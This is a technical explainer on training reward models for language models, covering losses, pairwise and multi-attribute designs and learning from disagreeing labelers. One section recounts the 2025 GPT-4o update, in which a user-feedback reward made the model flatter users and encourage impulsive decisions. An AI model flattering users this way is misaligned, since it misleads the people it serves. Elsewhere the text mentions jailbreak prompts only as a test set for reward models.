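- doubling the parameters adds 0.007 × 0.693 ≈ 0.005, or half a percentage point
- doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693 ≈ 0.010, or one percentage point.

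If the logarithm were in base 10, doubling the parameters would add about 0.2 points and doubling the data about 0.5. With either base, doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the parameters. To match the gain from doubling the data through size alone, a developer would need a model about 4.4 times as large.

These returns are small. Under the formula, a 52-billion-parameter model reaches 71.5% accuracy with 80,000 comparisons and would need about 22 million to reach 80%. Label noise would probably stop the improvement sooner, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

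The formula also doesn't fit other data. When the team trained on the summarization comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, the learning curves changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple formula fit. The team suggests this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. On Anthropic's data, the trend was less regular when the researchers mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

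Larger models were also better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness at once, a benefit the formula leaves out. When the team gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their usual weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest, so the balance of the data mattered less for larger models.

### When a smaller reward model does as well

In the table of fine-tuning results, the 7B model without forum pretraining was slightly better than the 72B model at mathematics after 7,000 pairs, and the two were almost equal after 800,000. With forum pretraining, the 72B model was clearly ahead. The larger model may already have had the relevant knowledge but needed more comparisons to learn to use it for scoring. On general knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, however, the 72B model was ahead by 70% to 64% even with 7,000 pairs and no forum pretraining.

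A smaller reward model can also outscore a larger one because its base model is better at the task. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on mathematics, compared with 69.9 for one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Qwen's models are strong at mathematics. Across all subjects, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, slightly more than the 72.2 of one built on the 70B version of instruction-tuned Tulu 3. *RewardBench 2* reused the best settings from its smaller models for the 70B ones, so more tuning might have put the larger models ahead in these comparisons or widened their lead in others.

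Better data can outweigh a large difference in size. With the same training data, moving from the 8B to the 70B version of Llama 3.1 Instruct raised the *RewardBench 2* score from 72.8 to 76.1. Skywork AI's 8B model, also based on Llama 3.1, scored 84.1. Its developers trained it on the 26 million filtered pairs described in the previous section, which is the most likely reason for its lead, although the two teams' training methods also differed.

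On RMB's harmlessness test, Wang and colleagues' 7B models beat their 72B models with all three fine-tuning datasets, both with and without forum pretraining. The researchers suggest that forum pretraining makes a reward model too wary of requests that only sound harmful. That may contribute, but it can't explain why the larger models also did worse without forum pretraining.

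## Scalar and pairwise reward models and their training losses

A language model's output layer gives a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, a developer usually replaces that layer with one that outputs a judgment, then chooses a loss to minimize in training. The standard design scores each response separately and uses a loss based on the Bradley–Terry formula. Other designs are meant to use information the standard one ignores, such as the strength of a preference, or to limit the damage from wrong labels.

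### How a scalar reward model produces a score

1. A tokenizer splits the prompt and the response into tokens and adds a special token at the end.
2. The *transformer*, the network that makes up nearly all of a language model, computes a list of numbers for each token, the token's *hidden state*. A hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last one can reflect the whole response.
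3. A linear layer multiplies each number in the last hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The total is the score.

The hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. Suppose it had only three, and the learned weights were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. If response A's last hidden state is (0.5, −1, 2), its score is 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.2. If response B's is (1, 0.6, −0.2), its score is 0.4 + 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.4. The first section's example used these scores, and the calculations below do too.

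The scoring layer is a tiny part of the model, and training it alone gives a less accurate reward model than training the transformer too. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained reward models on 400,000 preference pairs, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 72.1% when they also trained the transformer and 63.8% when they froze the transformer.

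### Comparing two responses in one pass

A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both responses as a single input and outputs the probability that the first response is better. PairRM (2023) puts separator tokens between the texts and applies a classification layer to the last token. Because the input contains both responses, the model can compare details directly, such as the line at which two proofs diverge. A scalar model scores each proof separately, so the score doesn't depend on the alternative.

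However, a pairwise model's output may favor a different response when the two responses swap places. This can't happen with scalar scores, because r(A) − r(B) is always the negative of r(B) − r(A). In a pairwise model, tokens in the second response can attend to the first response, but not vice versa. Developers can shuffle the order during training, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. A later section covers measurements of this effect.

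A developer can enforce consistency by running the model in both orders. Let s(A, B) be the log-odds that A is better when A comes first, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by B's. The combined score

[s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2

always changes sign when A and B swap places. Suppose the model gives A a 70% chance when A comes first and 60% when A comes second. The log-odds in A's favor are 0.85 and 0.41. They average 0.63, which corresponds to a 65% chance in either order.

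The number of passes a pairwise model needs to compare every pair rises quickly with the number of responses, because N responses form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. For best-of-16, a scalar model needs 16 passes. A pairwise model needs 120, or 240 if it judges each pair in both orders, and each pass covers two responses. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, but a single mistake can eliminate the best response.

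### Cyclic preferences

Suppose three labelers rank three responses. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, because r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A). The best fit under the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

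A pairwise model can represent this cycle, but at the cost of many more comparisons. The *General Preference Model* of Zhang and colleagues needs only one pass per response. It turns each response into an embedding instead of a single score, and a fixed formula compares the embeddings. With two numbers per response, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the log-odds that A is better are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

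If both embeddings have length 1, they are points on a circle, and s is the sine of the angle from A to B. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the sine of the angle from each response to the next is 0.87, so the model predicts a 70% chance that A beats B, that B beats C, and that C beats A. Swapping two responses changes the sign of s, so the predicted chances that A beats B and that B beats A always add up to 1.

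The Bradley–Terry formula is a special case in which the embedding's second number is always 1. The embeddings (1.2, 1) and (0.4, 1) give 1.2 × 1 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, the usual difference in scores. The full model uses several pairs of numbers per response and computes each pair's weight from the prompt.

Zhang's team tested this on four sets of artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63% correctly. A scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or 67%. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the result shows the model can represent cycles, but not that it can predict them for new prompts. It also doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary preference data.

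Embeddings have a weakness of their own. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, considered a cycle of responses plus one response that is better than all of them. On a circle, a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. The members of a cycle spread all the way around, so no position beats them all. More dimensions help, but the paper proves that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no place for the best response. Huang's group therefore adds an ordinary difference in scores to the cyclic term:

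s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term.

The cyclic term can't exceed a fixed size, so a high enough score puts a response ahead of every member of the cycle.

### The Bradley–Terry loss and its gradient

If a labeler chose A over B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that label a probability of σ(r(A) − r(B)). Training looks for the weights that make all the labels together as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the largest value into the smallest. Each pair then contributes

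L = −log σ(Δ), where Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected).

If the labeler chose A, and the scores are 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, then Δ is 0.8, σ(Δ) is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the labeler had chosen B, Δ would be −0.8 and the loss 1.17.

The gradient shows how strongly each pair changes the model. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), which is −0.31 here, so a training step raises A's score and lowers B's, both with a weight of 0.31. This weight is the probability the model gave the response the labeler rejected. It is 0.05 when Δ is 3, 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.95 when Δ is −3. Pairs that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order therefore have the most influence, and these include pairs with wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) incorrectly states that the weight is largest for pairs with similar scores.

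The loss approaches zero as Δ grows but never reaches it, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores unless labels conflict. If 69% of labelers choose A and 31% choose B, the average derivative is σ(Δ) − 0.69, which is zero when the predicted probability of A being chosen is also 69%.

Most datasets have few labels per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with public chatbot rankings, which use the same formula. In one such ranking, each of 130 chatbots was compared more than 26,000 times on average. A response in a preference dataset may appear in only one comparison, far too few to estimate its score separately. Training still works because one network scores every response, so each comparison also affects the scores of similar responses. Sun's team proves that for a network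 on top of fixed embeddings, the learned score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that a true reward exists, that it changes smoothly with the embedding, and that few comparisons have a nearly certain outcome.

### Fixing the zero point

As the first section explained, adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change any prediction. If c(x) is the constant for prompt x, then

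[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the pairwise loss or its gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, proves that this holds even when the number differs from prompt to prompt. After training, scores for one prompt may therefore center on 5 and scores for another on −3, even though the responses are equally good.

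This doesn't affect best-of-N, which compares responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, it makes the policy's rewards vary for reasons unrelated to quality, unless the algorithm subtracts the average reward for each prompt.

A centering penalty removes this freedom:

L = −log σ(Δ) + λ[r(chosen) + r(rejected)]².

The Bradley–Terry term doesn't change when both scores shift by the same amount, so the penalty alone determines their overall level. Shifting scores of 1.2 and 0.4 by c makes their sum 1.6 + 2c, which is zero when c is −0.8. The scores become 0.4 and −0.4, and the gap is still 0.8. The penalty's weight, λ, has to be small, perhaps 0.01, because a large penalty would also shrink the gaps.

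The centered scores still aren't comparable across prompts, because two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another would both average zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting a running mean from the scores as a remedy, but this does less because it shifts scores for all prompts by about the same amount.

### Strong, doubtful and tied preferences

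Several losses change how training on a pair affects the gap between its two scores. The table shows this effect as a weight at Δ = 0.8, where a positive weight widens the gap and a negative weight narrows it.

| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 0.31 |
| Margin of 1 | −log σ(Δ − 1) | 0.55 |
| Scaled by a strength of 3 | −3 log σ(Δ) | 0.93 |
| Label smoothing of 10% | −0.9 log σ(Δ) − 0.1 log σ(−Δ) | 0.21 |
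| Tie as half a win each | −0.5 log σ(Δ) − 0.5 log σ(−Δ) | −0.19 |

The margin and scaled losses use the strength of a preference, which the plain loss ignores. According to *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a loss that ignores the distance between responses can lead the reward model to overfit noisy data. A margin requires a larger gap between the two responses' rewards before the loss becomes small, so developers set larger margins for stronger preferences. Scaling the loss has the same effect as repeating a strong preference several times in the training data. In NVIDIA's tests for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the scaled loss did much better on RewardBench than the plain or margin loss. Wang and colleagues therefore used it for HelpSteer3-Preference.

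*Label smoothing* is meant to address wrong labels and overconfidence. A setting of 10% treats every label as having a 10% chance of being wrong. The weight reaches zero when the model is 90% confident in the label, at a gap Δ of about 2.2, and training narrows any larger gap. This stops scores from growing without limit, but it barely reduces the influence of labels that are clearly wrong. When Δ is −5, the weight is still 0.89, compared with 0.99 for the plain loss.

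Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that labelers answer at random 10% of the time. This makes the probability of a label 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, which never falls below 5%. At a Δ of −5, the label's weight in the gradient is only 0.11, so a label that strongly contradicts the model's rewards has little influence. But the model also learns slowly from its own confident mistakes.

Yang and colleagues tested margins and smoothing and found no consistent benefit from either. With 40,000 training pairs, smoothing raised a 7-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 68.2 to 72.1 but lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's from 64.5 to 61.1. Adding a margin lowered the larger model's score to 62.8 and raised the smaller one's to 66.1.

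The Bradley–Terry formula assigns no probability to ties. Developers can drop tied pairs, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, but that discards evidence that two responses are equally good. They can also count a tie as half a win for each side, which moves the scores together. A third option adds a threshold t to give ties their own probability: A wins with probability σ(r(A) − r(B) − t), B wins with probability σ(r(B) − r(A) − t), and the remainder is the probability of a tie. If A scores 1.2, B scores 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, A has a 57% chance of winning, B has 21%, and a tie has 21%.

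### Training on ratings

If annotators rate each response on a scale, the reward model can learn to predict the rating directly. The usual loss is the squared error, (r − rating)². The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the Bradley–Terry loss, which constrains only the differences between scores. Suppose annotators give response A a 3 and response B a 2. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 put the responses in the right order, but their squared errors are 3.24 and 2.56, so training on squared error raises both scores toward the ratings.

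Ratings fix the zero point of the reward scale and record how much better one response is than another. A model can also learn to rank responses from them. If every predicted rating is within half a point of the true one, the model will correctly order any two responses whose true ratings differ by more than one point. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument, in which a smaller average squared error limits how often the model misorders pairs. The argument assumes accurate ratings, but one annotator may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and the model then has to fit differences between annotators as well as between responses.

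### Classifying winners and losers

Sun and colleagues argue that developers often don't need accurate preference probabilities. Best-of-N needs only the correct order, so any scores that rank responses correctly will do, even if the gaps between them are wrong. They propose splitting up the pairs and training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response was a winner or a loser:

L = −log σ(r(chosen)) − log σ(−r(rejected)).

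If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the two loss terms are 0.26 and 0.91. Training raises the winner's score with a weight of 0.23 and lowers the loser's with a weight of 0.60. The loser's weight is larger because 0.4 is too high for a response labeled "loser". Adding a constant to both scores would change this loss, so the zero point is no longer arbitrary. Another advantage is that developers can use any standard classifier, including decision-tree methods.

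The weakness is that a response's label depends on the response it was compared with. Even if both responses to a prompt are excellent, one is labeled the loser, and training lowers its score.

The researchers compared the two losses in over 12,000 runs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They trained small models on fixed embeddings, using an open reward model as the gold reward to produce labels with controlled error rates. They then measured the gold reward of the response each model scored highest out of 500. The classifiers generally did better, and their results worsened less as the share of wrong labels rose, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels usually contain more errors than that, which favors classification, but people's errors aren't random in the way the errors in these experiments were. The experiments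 also didn't test whether the result holds when training changes the whole language model.

Neither loss requires the two responses to answer the same prompt. Sun's team found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the results, especially when responses to the same prompt were close in quality and therefore easier to mislabel. A gold reward model can always label a pair from different prompts, but a person may be unable to say whether a poem is better than tax advice. If the gold model learned from same-prompt comparisons, its scores for different prompts aren't properly comparable either.

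### Keeping what the base model knows

A reward model with billions of parameters can memorize tens of thousands of labels. The simplest way to limit this is to train for few *epochs*, or passes through the data, often just one. The model can still overfit within one epoch if responses appear in several pairs. This happened when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled together all the pairs from the InstructGPT rankings, in which one response could appear in eight pairs. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a prompt in a single update.

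Another common protection is *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so discourages very large scores. Its effect in fine-tuning can be tiny. In the usual form, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01, weights shrink by about 0.1% over 10,000 steps. Weight decay also pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their values in the base model, so it doesn't specifically protect what the base model learned.

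Yang and colleagues try to protect that knowledge directly. A new scoring layer starts with random weights, and its early updates can distort the hidden states that the base model learned in pretraining. Their method keeps the original language output layer next to the scoring layer, with both using the same hidden states, and trains on

L = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss.

The setting α controls the balance between the scoring loss and the text-generation loss. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable under the language layer. Two other versions use losses similar to DPO's, which also make the rejected response less probable. The hidden states must therefore stay useful for writing text while the model learns to score responses.

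In 2024, the team trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested the models on held-out pairs from that dataset and on two out-of-distribution sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments of responses to the MT-Bench questions. Each cell gives the accuracy after 40,000 and after 400,000 training pairs.

| Method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
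|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 68.8 / 72.1 | 70.3 / 73.4 | 69.1 / 71.2 |
| With a margin | 69.6 / 72.0 | 69.8 / 75.0 | 71.0 / 72.6 |
| With label smoothing | 68.5 / 71.5 | 68.8 / 72.1 | 71.9 / 71.2 |
| Three reward models combined | 69.9 / 72.8 | 72.2 / 76.8 | 71.1 / 73.7 |
| With the simplest text loss | 71.5 / 73.2 | 78.7 / 79.8 | 73.0 / 73.4 |

The text loss helped more on the out-of-distribution sets than on held-out pairs, and more when training data was scarce. With 40,000 pairs, it beat the plain loss with 400,000 pairs on both out-of-distribution sets. On RewardBench, the text loss raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs from 68.2 to 78.4. With 400,000 pairs the gain was smaller, from 76.3 to 77.6, or to 79.5 with a simpler scoring layer.

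The text loss also helped when the team used reward scores to select responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on 20,000 pairs labeled by a gold reward model, then used them to choose among up to 405 responses. The average gold reward rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. The gold model was also trained on Unified-Feedback, so this test doesn't show how well the method works for people with different preferences.

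### Comparisons with the training data held fixed

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared training on ratings with training on preferences, using annotations of both kinds for the same responses. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 93.0 on RewardBench when trained to predict helpfulness ratings and 92.7 when trained on preferences with the scaled Bradley–Terry loss. Training on ratings first and then on preferences gave 93.7, so using both kinds of label mattered more than the choice between the two losses.

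Two other comparisons, by Zhang et al. and Huang et al., changed the form of the output but kept nearly the same loss. Both used about 80,000 training pairs from Skywork's 2024 dataset. The table shows the best result for each type of model. "Hybrid" is the version that adds a score to the cyclic term.

| Model | 2B, RewardBench | 8B, RewardBench | 2B, *RewardBench 2* | 8B, *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
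| Bradley–Terry | 74.85 | 90.56 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model | 82.29 | 91.90 | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid | not tested by Zhang's team | not tested by Zhang's team | 57.63 | 70.95 |

The General Preference Model's large advantage at 2 billion parameters nearly disappeared on the newer, harder benchmark. The table also favors the embedding models, because it shows their best result from more than one embedding size. Huang's group cites the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers as evidence that it handles ties well. For the 8-billion-parameter models, that lead was 74.51 to 73.53. Scores on this part of the benchmark move in steps of about one point, so the difference appears to be a single question.

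The effect on policies is also mixed. Zhang's team trained policies for three rounds with 2-billion-parameter preference models and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the responses. The policy trained with the General Preference Model won 45.6% of comparisons against a reference model, while the one trained with Bradley–Terry won 42.1%. But the first policy's responses were 17% longer, and after an adjustment for length its win rate was 36.1%, compared with 40.0% for the Bradley–Terry policy.

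The three 8-billion-parameter models in the table score within one point of each other on *RewardBench 2*. Skywork AI's filtered data appears to have raised the score of a scalar model of the same size by far more than that.

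## Scoring several attributes and several kinds of preference

The losses in the previous section mostly fit the model to one overall judgment of each response. A developer can instead train the model to predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, safety and length. To rank responses or train a policy, the developer must then combine the ratings into one number, which means deciding how much of one quality to give up for more of another.

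### Predicting several ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a scoring layer with five outputs: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three annotators rated each of about 21,000 responses from 0 to 4 on every attribute, and the model learned to predict the ratings by regression.

The five ratings are partly redundant. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so the two are nearly interchangeable, but verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness. The team had the model predict verbosity separately so that it could learn to distinguish length from quality.

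A higher rating on an attribute isn't always better. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) uses *HelpSteer2*'s attributes and tells an AI judge that complexity and verbosity describe a response and are not targets to maximize. Whoever combines the ratings has to decide whether each one should raise or lower the reward, and by how much.

### Fixed weights

The simplest method multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for concision, while response B scores 3 for both.

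- With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for concision, A gets 3.2 + 0.2 = 3.4 and B gets 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0.
- With equal weights, A gets 2.5 and B gets 3.0.

A wins whenever helpfulness has more than two thirds of the weight.

An attribute's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. If helpfulness scores vary twice as much as concision scores, equal weights give helpfulness about twice the influence. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, therefore standardizes the scores of different reward models before combining them.

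### The user-feedback reward in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behavior. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

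The account doesn't include the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering one 3 points ahead. The candid response wins by 0.2 points if user ratings get 20% of the weight, but the flattering one wins by 0.2 if they get 30%.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model also did well in offline tests and a small user trial, though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a specific test for sycophancy. The company called its explanation an early assessment and listed fresher data and changes to memory as possible contributors, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the new reward.

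### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights treat every prompt alike. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, but much less for a math problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, calculates its weights from the prompt:

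1. A linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model predicts 19 ratings, such as honesty, safety and code readability. These come from eight datasets with different scales, which the researchers converted to a range of 0 to 1. No response had all 19 ratings, so training skipped the missing ones.
2. The model subtracts a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each rating. The researchers chose the multiples so that the corrected ratings had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.
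3. A small *gating network* reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1.
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings.

The gating network learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The developer no longer sets the weights by hand, but the weights depend on which responses the labelers preferred in those pairs.

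Suppose one response complies with a request and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.3 and 1.0. If helpfulness gets 80% of the weight and safety gets 20%, the first response scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.44. If those weights are swapped, the refusal scores higher, 0.86 to 0.26. The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so both responses get the same weights.

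A developer can check which ratings contributed to a score. However, *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for inspecting reward models, warns against summarizing ArmoRM's reward as a single direction in its hidden states, because the weights on the ratings change with the prompt.

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its frozen transformer. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. But ArmoRM also learned from ratings that the earlier model didn't have, and the researchers didn't compare the gating network with fixed weights, so the results don't show how much the network contributed.

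### Limits and conditions

A weight sets an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm. Developers may find it easier to set a limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harmfulness. The policy learns to earn the highest average reward it can while keeping its average cost within the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity to maximize as the average of

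r(x, y) − λ[c(x, y) − d],

where r is the reward, c the cost and d the limit. Training raises the multiplier λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under the limit.

Suppose d is 0, one response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. When λ is 0.2, they score 2.6 and 2.2, so the more harmful response wins. When λ is 1, they score 1 and 3, and the less harmful one wins. The multiplier λ acts as a weight whose value is learned during training.

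Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can meet it and still produce a few very harmful responses if the others are harmless enough. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. The paper's own method leaves the policy unchanged and applies the trade-off while the policy generates text. All of these methods rely on the cost model, so harm that the cost model doesn't detect won't count toward the limit.

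Developers can combine weights with limits. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses chosen weights for ordinary goals and learned multipliers for goals with limits. Developers can also make one quality a condition for rewarding another. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model specializing in conciseness earns a reward for short answers only when they are correct.

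### Trade-off curves

Developers can put off the choice by training several policies with different weights and comparing the results. *PoEM*, for example, combines ArmoRM's helpfulness and safety scores in proportions of 50/50, 75/25 and 25/75. A policy is on the trade-off curve, or *Pareto frontier*, if no other policy is better on one attribute without being worse on another. The curve shows how much helpfulness developers give up for each gain in safety.

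Some points on the curve can't get the highest weighted score under any weights. In the earlier example, a response C with 3.4 for helpfulness and 1.8 for concision would be more concise than A and more helpful than B. But C beats A only if helpfulness has less than 57% of the weight, and beats B only if helpfulness has more than 75%, so it never beats both. A rule that requires at least 1.5 for concision and then picks the most helpful response would choose C.

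### Fitting one score to people who disagree

Labelers may apply different standards without anyone recording who used which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeler was. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such labels ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others on average. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give each response any score.

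Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. Each response then wins these shares of its comparisons:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most labelers prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, A would come first, so the learned ranking depends on which other responses people compared. Labelers also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A to B falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

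Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan's team imagines a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants leaves 80% of users 1 unit worse off and the other 20% 20 units better off. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grants out, so the reward model gives higher scores to responses that omit them.

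The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context affects all responses in the same random way. But ranking by average benefit could give too much influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

### Predicting a range of scores

The researchers' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

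Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 87%. Standard deviations of 2 lower it to 61%. A *categorical* version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels. The range represents disagreement, which more data won't necessarily reduce.

The team tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where labelers judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. When trained on the helpfulness pairs, the mean-and-variance model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness pairs and 53% for both together. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected the mixed standards without being given information about them.

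The team then used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. A "cautious" score is the value that the model estimates the response has a 99% chance of exceeding.

| Reward model | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness pairs only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
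| Standard, harmlessness pairs only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did better than the standard model on jailbreaks only when they used the cautious scores. These scores penalize any response that people disagree about, which could include one that helps a minority a great deal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a 2024 method that instead optimizes for the group with the lowest reward. This method protects minorities more directly, but it requires a way to identify the groups.

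### Finding preference directions without ratings

Attribute ratings are expensive, and few datasets record who made each comparison. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for different kinds of preference in ordinary comparisons.

For each of 550,000 pairs of responses, the method subtracts the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. Each direction can serve as the weights of a scoring layer, so a model whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 possible rewards.

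To fit a new user, the method calculates the Bradley–Terry loss Lᵢ of each direction i on a few of that user's comparisons. Direction i gets a weight proportional to e^(−Lᵢ). With two directions whose losses are 0.3 and 0.7, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40. The language model needs no further training.

The team tested this on five kinds of preference, including humor and scientific rigor, using the top 100 directions and five example comparisons for each kind. The table shows average accuracy. The random directions also used the five examples, but the single scoring layer did not.

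| Scoring method | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained scoring layer | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Best set of random directions | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

For the smaller model, random directions gave nearly three quarters of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from having many directions and using a few examples to choose among them. Using principal components added a smaller but clear gain.

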